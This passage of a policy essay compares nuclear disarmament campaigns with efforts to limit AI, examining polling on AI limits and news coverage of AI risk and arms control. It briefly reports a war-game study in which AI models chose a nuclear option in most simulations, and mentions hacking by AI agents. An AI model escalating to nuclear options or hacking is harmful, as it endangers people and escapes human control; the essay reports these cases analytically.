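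Public support did not bring America's allies into the treaty. In 1998 polls, 78 percent of Japanese people favoured destroying all nuclear weapons, yet Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, has not joined. Similarly, a ban on superintelligence signed only by countries that could not build it might embarrass the United States and China but would not slow them down.

### The experts' quieter route

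Experts could influence governments without mass protests. From the late 1950s, the Pugwash conferences, which Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat developed, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. Evangelista concludes in *Unarmed Forces* that people working across borders sometimes played a crucial part in moderating Soviet policy because they supplied a closed society with information and ideas.

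To explain this kind of influence, the political scientist Emanuel Adler describes the American arms control experts in *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) as an epistemic community, the kind of network that Maas thinks can start arms control. By Adler's definition, members of such a community are recognised as experts and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted.

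No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theory. A group of economists, physicists and strategists argued that even enemies share an interest in avoiding war, and should limit any weapon that gives either side a reason to strike first. The American government adopted these ideas as its basis for negotiating, and they then spread to the Soviet Union. In 1972 they became the foundation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences on the theory that a country confident of blocking retaliation might be more willing to attack.

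The experts achieved something that a mass movement probably could not have. It is hard to imagine a million people marching against their own country's defences, and Adler notes that most senior American officers found the experts' theories odd. But by 1972 the Soviet Union also had practical reasons to limit missile defences, including the expense of an unrestricted arms race, and it is hard to separate the effects of persuasion and self-interest using Adler's theory.

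### When experts and protesters needed each other

Public campaigning and expert work often overlapped. Adler records that SANE sometimes helped the arms control experts, although it wanted a much more radical peace than they did. Many scientists would have preferred complete disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure, a compromise the peace movement helped make possible. Forsberg was both an expert and an organiser, which may be why the Freeze proposal was simple enough to print on a ballot and respectable enough for city councils.

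A movement creates demand for a policy, but someone must have one ready. Knopf points out that once protest has put talks on the agenda, officials have to hold meetings and write briefing papers, which gives experts with prepared ideas a chance to be heard. Without protest, officials might ignore those ideas.

Leaders can also use claims of expertise to shut the public out. In April 1982 Reagan said he sympathised with people who spoke of the horrors of nuclear war, but he opposed a freeze, arguing that only he had "all the facts necessary" to reduce the danger. Maar blames the Freeze's decline partly on its move from small towns to Washington, where politicians used its popularity and diluted its demands. He also blames Reagan's Star Wars programme, announced in 1983, which gave frightened voters something else to hope for.

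Wittner warns that hawks can also use public fear to argue for more weapons, so campaigners need a practical alternative to offer. The equivalent risk in AI is that a government, told that the technology is immensely powerful, decides to build it first. Reagan's Star Wars speech and Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima suggest that this risk is real.

### Campaigns about AI

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026. Groups such as PauseAI have also protested outside the offices of AI companies.

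Signatures show that a demand has supporters, but signing takes almost no effort. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a ban. By Knopf's standard, the campaigns could still have succeeded in putting the subject on the agenda, since the two governments resumed talks on AI in 2026 and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown two months after the July letter. But new models and hacking incidents were also alarming officials in that period, and may have had the same effect without any letter. Historians can trace the influence of the Freeze because they have read the White House's memos, but nobody outside government can yet do this for the AI campaigns.

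AI campaigners also have a wider range of demands than nuclear campaigners did. Wittner (2009) argues in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* that the disarmament movement gained strength when its many organisations shared one simple goal, such as a halt to testing or a freeze. Some people worried about AI want a pause, while others want a permanent ban on superintelligence, a coordinated slowdown or a treaty on autonomous weapons. A government can easily put off each group by saying it is considering the others' ideas.

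Some researchers would rather build an epistemic community than a movement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, urges AI researchers to help lead arms control research because diplomats lack the tools to check what a military AI system will do. The paper gives the example of a detector that specialists developed to measure neutrons from warheads, which let INF inspectors tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are trying to use a model's internal calculations to work out how it behaves, but their methods do not yet convince experts generally, let alone a rival government.

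The neutron detector is a good argument for involving specialists, but not for having them lead, since it was useful only after politicians had agreed to ban the missile. Fujimoto and Benz themselves think it may be too early for AI arms control, and discuss confidence-building measures as an alternative.

AI researchers also fit Adler's definition poorly. Many of them share technical standards, but they disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and Adler's theory requires them to share causal beliefs of this kind. Shaw and colleagues appeal to a "global epistemic community concerned with human survival", which defines the group more by its worries than by its knowledge. However, Adler found that the arms control experts were themselves several factions, united mainly against their rivals. Perhaps AI researchers could likewise agree on how to check compliance with a limit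 while still disagreeing about how much the world needs one.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Campaigners can claim to speak for the public only if the public agrees with them. Several American surveys help show whether it does. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey weighted to be nationally representative. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about expert-level and superhuman AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a poll of likely voters. The University of Maryland asked about a treaty on weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked broader moral questions.

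| Survey | People asked | Proposal or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | How important is it that a responsible entity monitors and oversees the most capable AI systems? | 78% chose 6 or more out of 10; 48% chose 10 |
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
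| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they can control it | 82% in favour |
| University of Maryland | Americans; repeats a question from 2024 | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it | 74% in favour, down from 81% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Americans, 2026 | Is it wrong to create AI, whatever its benefits? | 49.5% said no |

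Only the Maryland survey asked about a treaty with an enforcement agency. Its result is also the most convincing, because respondents judged arguments for and against the ban before they answered. Seventy-five percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats supported the ban. But banning a type of weapon means giving up much less than limiting AI that businesses and hospitals use.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so its figures call for some caution. Its own summary, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, encourages independent researchers to run more such surveys. When the institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations were among the most popular answers and technology companies came fourth.

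RAND asked people in a survey whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that people distrust everyone on the list. Among those who did choose someone, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The second need not be international, so the result is weaker support for a global body than it first appears.

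People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to want a multinational partnership. Each extra point of importance on the ten-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing a partnership over "none of the above" by about 1.23, so five extra points would multiply them by about 2.8. People who worried more about China were more likely to choose the American government or private firms, but this worry had no clear effect on how many chose a multinational partnership.

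### How firm is the support?

The Freeze gives a rough idea of how support in polls compares with support in an actual vote. In five polls in 1983, an average of 72 percent favoured a freeze and 20 percent opposed it, and polls in 1982 had similar results. Leaving out the undecided, 78 percent were in favour. In the 1982 referendums, about 60 percent voted yes. The voters were not a sample of the whole country, so the comparison is loose, but a gap of 18 points is large. The administration had spent months arguing against the freeze before the referendums.

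Many people who liked the idea of a nuclear freeze had barely thought about it. In a 1982 Newsweek poll, 60 percent favoured a freeze, but 43 percent had not heard of the campaign. After that year's votes, the political scientist Austin Ranney observed that the issue had not aroused unusually high interest (Ranney, 1983). In 1984 most voters chose Reagan over a Democrat whose party had adopted the freeze.

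Support for AI limits could prove just as soft. The poll questions rarely mention drawbacks. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86 percent of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but it is hard to see why anyone would refuse one that had no drawbacks. The institute usefully tested whether support survived changes in wording. Support would face a harder test from an advertising campaign claiming that a treaty would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres and delay a cure for cancer.

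Voters also want things that can conflict. In RAND's survey, 72 percent rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10 for importance, and 78 percent gave oversight a similar rating, so at least half of respondents must have rated both highly (78 + 72 − 100 = 50). They can have both if oversight means domestic safety checks, but a treaty that slowed American companies would force them to choose, and none of these results shows which they would give up. People do not reject the technology itself, either. Almost half of those in the Wisconsin survey disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, and about two-thirds thought AI would help humanity push beyond its current limits.

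Shallow support can still move politicians. Reagan's aides feared the Freeze mainly because it might weaken Congress's support for new weapons or hurt the administration in the 1984 election. They could not know that it would do neither decisively, so they started talks early. An AI company or a president might make concessions for the same reason.

These surveys also don't show whether comparing AI to nuclear weapons changes anyone's mind. Testing that would require an experiment in which a random half of the respondents read the comparison before answering the same question about a treaty. With 500 people in each half, the difference in support would have to be about six percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual level. The comparison might raise support by making the danger vivid, or lower it by reminding people of a weapon they are glad their own country has.

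All the AI surveys here are American, so they leave out most of the people an AI catastrophe could kill. A treaty would need China's agreement in particular, and China's leaders do not face competitive elections. Soviet leaders didn't either, and the Westerners who influenced them did so mostly by talking to them and their scientists. If that precedent holds, a Chinese equivalent of the Pugwash conferences could influence Beijing more than any American poll or march.

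## How much news coverage there is, and why

People can ask for a say over a dangerous technology only if they know that someone is making decisions about it, and most would learn that from the news. AI in general clearly gets plenty of news coverage, and in September 2026 even the risk of human extinction made headlines. Agreements to control AI probably get far less attention, but nobody seems to have counted the stories about them.

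### What the counts include

For *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Felix Simon used Media Cloud, an open-source tool for searching online news, to examine more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. About 10 percent of stories mentioned AI and about 2 percent mentioned climate change. These figures include passing mentions, so a report on a bank's profits would count if it included a single remark about AI by the chief executive.

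Simon did not count stories about catastrophe or treaties separately, and a topic can get very little coverage even when the wider subject gets a lot. If one AI story in 100 dealt with international limits, such stories would make up one in 1,000 of all news stories, a twentieth of the share that mentioned climate change.

Two popular topics may also rarely appear in the same story. If AI and climate change overlapped only by chance, 0.2 percent of stories (10 percent of 2 percent) would mention both, but Simon found about 0.05 percent. Reporters seem to treat them as separate subjects, and may do the same with AI and arms control, which different desks usually cover.

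In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles about AI from 500 leading outlets in the first half of 2026. She works for CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for companies. "AI as an existential threat" was one of the 16 narratives she tracked, but it was not among the top four, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race. In coverage of how to govern AI, ethics accounted for 32 percent, regulation 22 percent and safety research 3 percent. None of her seven governance categories was specifically for treaties or checks between countries, so any stories about these are counted within those seven.

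Her sample averages two articles per outlet per month, which is enough to show the mix of AI news but not how much of it there was.

The AI risks that news stories mention also differ between countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted stories from six countries by type of risk and found significant differences for every type except privacy and security. An English-language count may therefore be a poor guide to what people read in China, whose agreement any treaty would need.

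### New START's week in the news

Nuclear arms control gets broad coverage when a treaty ends. As New START expired in February 2026, the PBS News Hour opened with Nick Schifrin's report on it. NPR ran a three-and-a-half-minute item, *New START treaty between the U.S. and Russia expires Thursday* (Maynes and Inskeep, 2026). The Arms Control Association lists articles that quoted its experts that day, including ones from CNN, Channel News Asia, the Chicago Tribune and Russia's TASS. In *The End of New START and What's Next?*, the association says more than 130 outlets cited its experts in the week ending 6 February.

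That figure comes from an organisation counting its own mentions, and it covers everything its experts discussed, including Iran and North Korea. Without a figure for an ordinary week, nobody can tell how much of it was due to the treaty. No systematic count of stories about the expiry seems to exist. The burst of coverage was probably short. The association's list of citations shows that by late February reporters were asking the same experts about Iranian missiles and a Saudi enrichment deal.

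### What changed after July 2026

In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* could plausibly claim that people had moved on from the subject, but six months later they were talking about it again.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post on X had more than 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Fortune (2026) wrote that this might be the first warning about AI to become truly mainstream. A press review in the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted coverage of the warnings in The Wall Street Journal, Der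 Spiegel and The Times of London.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) later put the views at 142 million. But X may count a view when someone only scrolls past, and it can count the same person several times. None of these sources counts news stories. Simon's and Sanchis's figures end in June, before the summer's hacking incidents, the September warnings and the summits in Washington and Shenzhen. Stories about catastrophe clearly surged, but by how much is unknown.

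The summits also made news around the world. News sites in Singapore, India and the Czech Republic reported Bessent's claim that people would stay involved in military decisions. Diplomacy on AI can therefore get international coverage, but these examples don't show how much it got or how much of the coverage explained verification.

| Subject | Best available count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
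| AI in general | About 10% of stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets, January 2025 to June 2026 (Simon) | How many of the stories were mainly about AI |
| AI catastrophe | Outside the top four of 16 AI narratives in early 2026 (Sanchis) | Its share of all news; everything after June |
| International control of AI | None found | Everything |
| Nuclear arms control | More than 130 outlets cited one group's experts in the week New START expired (Arms Control Association) | The number of stories; ordinary weeks |

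### Events and the people who make them

Climate change is a useful test of the many explanations people offer for thin coverage, because it is also a global danger and researchers have counted news stories about it for years. An explanation that fails for climate change may still hold for AI, but it would need better evidence.

Editors want something that happened today. A danger that grows slowly, or a treaty that works, gives them nothing new to report, so coverage should come in bursts. Coverage of New START and climate change fits this pattern. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* includes counts from the media watchdog FAIR, which searched 248 American outlets. Climate change's share of coverage peaked at 3.4 percent in October 2021, just before a major UN conference, and was just under 1 percent in January 2026.

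AI news follows company announcements in much the same way. Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, says in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that reporters rarely return to ask whether a product worked. This habit limits coverage of verification research even more, because that research rarely involves a launch. A paper on how to monitor the cables between chips, for example, is no more urgent on the day it appears than a month later.

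Events alone are not enough to produce heavy coverage, however. In March 2026 the western United States had a heatwave that scientists called virtually impossible without climate change, yet climate made up only 1.1 percent of American news. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI scientists, quit his job in May 2023 to warn about AI, and two senior safety figures left OpenAI a year later. All three drew far less reaction than Coxon, who was almost unknown and had been at Anthropic for four months. Fortune attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres, an anger that barely existed in 2023 and made people receptive to Coxon's warning. The summer's hacking incidents may also have helped, and comparing three moments can't separate the effects of the two.

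Reporters also depend on powerful people to tell them what matters. If this explains coverage, a subject should get less of it when leaders stop talking about it, even if the problem gets worse. Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, a Quiet Media, a Silenced Majority* (2026) draws on conversations with more than 30 climate journalists on several continents, who broadly agreed that news coverage often mirrors what political leaders discuss. FAIR's figures fit this pattern, with climate stories averaging 2.2 percent of American online news from January 2021 to November 2024 and 1.2 percent from December 2024, the month after Donald Trump's re-election, to March 2026. The timing suggests that Trump's silence on the climate may have contributed to the drop, but other things changed at the same time, so the figures don't prove it.

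In the AI articles Sanchis studied, chief executives made up 30 percent of the commentators and other senior executives 25 percent. Regulators made up 22 percent, academics 14 percent, and campaign groups and think tanks together only 3 percent. Most research on verifying AI agreements comes from academics and think tanks. Executives talk readily about their products and sometimes about the risk of human extinction, but have little reason to bring up foreign inspections of their data centres.

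CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* found that Sam Altman and Elon Musk together had 58 percent of the coverage of AI leaders in early 2026, close to the 60 percent in an earlier study of 12,000 articles from 2025. But Dario Amodei's share rose from 4 to 17 percent after Anthropic's public quarrels with the US government, which suggests that conflict with officials can attract reporters when years of statements about safety had not. If so, AI treaties may get more coverage when governments argue about them than when researchers work out how to verify compliance with them.

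### Did the war crowd everything else out?

News outlets have limited space, and a war takes up a lot of it. FAIR found that stories containing "Iran" and "war" made up 10.5 percent of American news in March 2026. If those stories displaced all other subjects proportionally, each would lose about a tenth of its share, so a subject with 1.3 percent of coverage would fall to about 1.2 percent.

That is too small to explain the decline in climate coverage, which had already fallen from 2.4 percent in 2021 to 1.3 percent in 2025 and reached its lowest point in January 2026, before the war. Several of the journalists who spoke to Covering Climate Now blamed a "firehose" of news that also included immigration protests and the Epstein files. Together, these stories could displace much more coverage than the war alone. But the Spanish-language network Telemundo kept a popular weekly programme on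 climate even while concentrating on immigration.

A war can also bring attention to related subjects. Sanchis found that coverage of military AI surged after the conflict with Iran began. But 41 percent of the coverage she found on AI in defence was about national security and strategic competition, compared with 18 percent for military applications and autonomous weapons combined. Reporters may therefore write more about AI and war without writing more about limits on AI.

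Journalists don't always make connections that seem obvious to specialists. FAIR found that of 5,012 American news stories in March 2026 that mentioned Iran and the price of oil or gas, only 219 also mentioned renewable energy or climate change.

### Specialists, secrets and owners

Many newsrooms have dismissed specialist reporters. The Washington Post made deep cuts to its climate team, and CBS and NBC also cut theirs. One CBS reporter and his producer had run 61 climate stories in 2025, which would be hard to replace. A general reporter would take longer to understand a difficult subject and might avoid it, so such cuts should reduce both the amount and the depth of coverage.

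However, the American broadcast networks cut their climate airtime by 35 percent in 2025, the year those 61 stories ran. The cuts probably worsened the decline, but they can't have started it.

Reporters write a great deal about AI, but few of them may be able to judge both the security of a chip and the wording of a treaty. Nobody seems to have counted them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, says that shallow or sensational technology stories cost less to produce and often attract more readers, while the best work tends to appear in specialist publications. That would help explain why the public hears that AI might kill everyone but seldom hears how two governments could verify an agreement to prevent it.

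Secrecy stops some stories. In the Reuters Institute's *Why some wars don't make headlines*, a journalist in Burkina Faso said that reporting on the fight against terrorism had become extremely dangerous unless one praised the government. American and Chinese officials also negotiate behind closed doors, and AI companies guard their research. If secrecy were the main obstacle, coverage should jump when insiders speak out, and it did after Coxon resigned. But anyone can read the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and most of the verification research, for free. Secrecy can explain why reporters know little about what officials would accept, but not why they write little about published plans.

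Owners or advertisers may also discourage stories that might hurt them. Covering Climate Now blames corporate owners, but mainly for cutting staff to protect profits rather than for killing particular stories. Porto points out that technology companies such as Google and Meta can change what people see on their sites, which gives them influence even over outlets they don't own. Negative coverage of AI rose from 13 percent in 2025 to 28 percent in early 2026 in Sanchis's samples, which is evidence against commercial interests suppressing criticism. An owner could still tolerate stories about AI scams while discouraging ones about strict limits on the industry. Evidence of this would have to come from inside newsrooms, and the climate interviews contain little.

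### Pictures, dread and difficult prose

An AI catastrophe has not happened, so news outlets have nothing to film, which should put the subject at a disadvantage against harms with visible victims. Climate change produces pictures of burning towns but gets only about 2 percent of coverage, and many wars get even less. In 2024 the Norwegian Refugee Council judged that all ten of the most neglected displacement crises had received "negligible" media coverage. An analysis cited by the Reuters Institute found more than 1,600 articles per civilian death from conflict in rich countries, compared with 17 in poor ones.

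So pictures of suffering don't guarantee coverage, and the September surge shows that a hypothetical harm can get plenty of coverage without them. The September stories did have a young man who had given up his job and a number that anyone could understand. Samuel Getachew, an Ethiopian journalist, made a related point to the Reuters Institute, saying that he tries to give readers a name and a face instead of statistics.

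Most of the evidence suggests that frightening news about AI attracts readers rather than putting them off. Freethink reports that The Guardian's article on the worst AI scenarios had five times as many readers in 2023 as its article on the best ones, and that an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. These figures don't cover people who had already stopped reading the news, and successes are more likely to be publicised than failures. Still, the figures give editors no reason to stop running stories about AI doom.

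It is harder to tell whether people avoid news about nuclear war. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* describes a survey of almost 600 Czech university students after Russia invaded Ukraine. About 40 percent said the possibility of nuclear war made them feel depressed and thought one very possible in their lifetimes. Students who followed the news more often were also more anxious in general, but the researchers questioned everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether the news made people anxious or anxious people read more of it. Neither result shows that students avoided the news.

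Climate journalists report that readers' interest depends on the kind of story. Audience data at one international outlet showed that nobody was reading stories about the latest scientific study, apparently because readers already knew the general picture, but BBC stories about wind turbine auctions and heat pumps drew huge audiences. If AI is similar, readers may tire of hearing that it is dangerous but stay interested in what someone could do about it. Stories about verification might then find readers, although the BBC stories were about things people can see or buy, unlike a treaty.

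Experts bear some responsibility too, since many write only for each other. Psychologists published almost nothing on nuclear risk between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s. Astrid Kause and colleagues reviewed the research since the 1980s and found only 256 suitable studies. More recent work tends to be about security policy instead of how people understand or react to the weapons. A journalist who wanted to explain how the public thinks about nuclear danger would have had little research to draw on.

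If experts' habits affect coverage, groups that make an effort to help reporters should get more of it. The Arms Control Association's week in February suggests that they do, since it had people ready to talk to several dozen reporters when they needed an explanation. But the treaty's expiry created that demand, and the same people could not have created it in an ordinary week.

Finally, journalists may hold back because they suspect hype, but suspicion now seems to affect how they write about AI danger more than whether they write about it. In September, sceptics added to the coverage by writing articles against the warnings. A Spiegel commentator quoted by Kommersant admitted that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed the warnings as publicity through fear, but the hacking by AI agents had changed his mind. Simon, by contrast, complained to Straight Arrow News that reporters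 tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

The comparison with climate change therefore best supports the explanation that news coverage depends on events and on powerful people. Together, these two factors also explain much of what happened to coverage of New START and AI in September. Neither gives reporters much reason to describe how an agreement would work before politicians start negotiating one.

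### A war game and a verification report

In early 2026 a university researcher published a study in which AI models played out simulated wars. Newsweek's headline was "AI Chooses Nuclear Option in 95% of War Simulations". According to *AI Hype Goes Nucular*, a hostile commentary, the story spread from New Scientist to Axios, Vox, Newsweek and NPR's *On the Media* within ten days. The commentator first heard of it from a friend in a restaurant, who said that 95 percent of AI models deploy nuclear weapons in war games. The headline had referred to 95 percent of simulations, and to choosing a nuclear "option" rather than deploying a weapon.

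The RAND working paper on verifying AI agreements, published the previous year by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, is a natural comparison for the war-game study. There seems to be no count of its coverage, so how much less widely it spread is unknown. But the two differ in ways that would matter to an editor. The war-game study had one alarming number and a plot familiar from films. The RAND paper described six layers of verification, and readers can't make sense of its findings unless they know why anyone would want to check a chip.

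Timing may explain any difference in coverage. The war-game story appeared around the time Anthropic was quarrelling with the Pentagon over military uses of its models and the United States was attacking Iran, so it seemed to be about that week's news. Neither work had been peer reviewed, so that doesn't explain the difference.

The commentator argues that the story distracts from that quarrel and those attacks, and that it makes chatbots look cleverer than they are. It may have done so for some readers. But the commentator leaves criticism of the study's methods to a later post, so the claim that the finding is false or meaningless has little support in this one. Even a simplified number can draw attention to a real question, in this case whether armed forces should let a model advise on nuclear weapons.

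Technical proposals can reach a wider public. The science magazine Nautilus ran an interview about the "hardwired pause," an October 2026 proposal to replace chips that can train AI with chips that can't. Its supporters also explained it in the Indian newspaper Mint and in Spanish. The proposal had several advantages over the RAND paper, including a simple idea, a memorable comparison with stealing from the Louvre, and good timing, a few weeks after Coxon's warning. Its coverage is one more reason to think that press attention depends partly on experts' willingness to write for outsiders.

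### The charge that the press exaggerates

Some critics think there is far too much coverage of AI catastrophe. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the press of falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone, and thinks the technology industry persuaded journalists to do it. Freethink argues that reporters leave out the movements behind the warnings. These are "rationality", which grew up around online forums about better reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity where it does the most good. A few very rich donors from these circles have paid for much of the work on AI risk, and articles rarely mention them.

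Freethink cites a study of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 percent concerned positive uses of AI. Broader samples have found more positive coverage. Sanchis classed 47 percent of her articles from early 2026 as positive and 28 percent as negative, while CARMA's figures for 2025 were 57 percent positive and 13 percent negative. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites earlier studies that also found mostly favourable coverage, one of them covering six decades. The British result differs partly because that study looked only at headlines, and only from the first months of ChatGPT.

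Over the long run, then, stories about doom do not dominate AI news. Sanchis found that loss of human oversight, the most covered AI risk in 2025, fell behind cybercrime and misinformation in early 2026. But one magazine cover announcing the end of humanity may leave more of an impression than 100 stories about office software. Her data also stop before September, the month Bode complains about.

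Bode's description fits some coverage less well than the rest. Axios, for example, attributed estimates of the risk to named researchers and explained that a 10 percent chance of doom can be their way of expressing great uncertainty. It did not claim that software had become aware, though it did describe the online reaction as a panic.

Freethink's request for more context is reasonable. The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive on Coxon's departure, but according to The Daily Wire, the story didn't mention until its tenth paragraph that he was new to the company. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he left before his shares vested and so has nothing to gain if his warning raises Anthropic's value. Readers would want to know both facts, but neither settles whether he is right, just as knowing who funds research on AI risk doesn't settle whether the research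 is right.

Other critics think the companies themselves benefit. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares them with the cigarette companies that responded to bad news about smoking in 1953 by asking for more research. In his view, AI companies instead flood the public with warnings about possible future risks. The theory has some appeal, since Coxon's warning and Hubinger's support for it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

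The September warnings worked badly as marketing. Axios reported that the AI companies were in "full panic" because they feared both political parties would rush to slow or stop AI. Several also had to explain why they were building something their own staff feared. A company might still profit from milder warnings that make its product sound powerful, so marketing may explain some of the companies' publicity but not the September warnings.

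Critics of panic and people who want more coverage of treaties can both be right, because a newspaper can print many predictions of extinction and almost nothing about how governments might check compliance with an agreement. More stories of the kind Bode dislikes would not explain how those checks might work.

### Do stories about doom distract from present harms?

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors made a similar complaint, urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editors' complaint.

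Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like The New York Times.

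Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. Asking these questions separately was an improvement, because someone may think extinction is very unlikely but enormously important.

Headlines about existential risks from AI made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, whereas ratings of these harms should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from them. The third experiment gave only weak support for this increase. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

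In the second experiment, existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which points towards distraction. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests can be expected to produce a few false positives. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the estimated effect was slightly positive and well within what chance could produce. Together, the results are best read as showing no consistent sign of distraction.

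The design is limited because participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the public hears about AI for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, but distraction would do the most harm when people have to choose between dangers, as a minister does with one bill to draft or an editor with one front page.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

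*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes the distraction argument premise by premise. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. The paper suggests, more simply, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the rapid development then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, people would not necessarily have neglected present harms as a result. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract from those harms.

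Researchers could test the institutional version by comparing what legislatures, regulators and funders did before and after September 2026. If the number of hearings on biased hiring software fell as the number on human extinction rose, the critics would have much better evidence than headlines alone.
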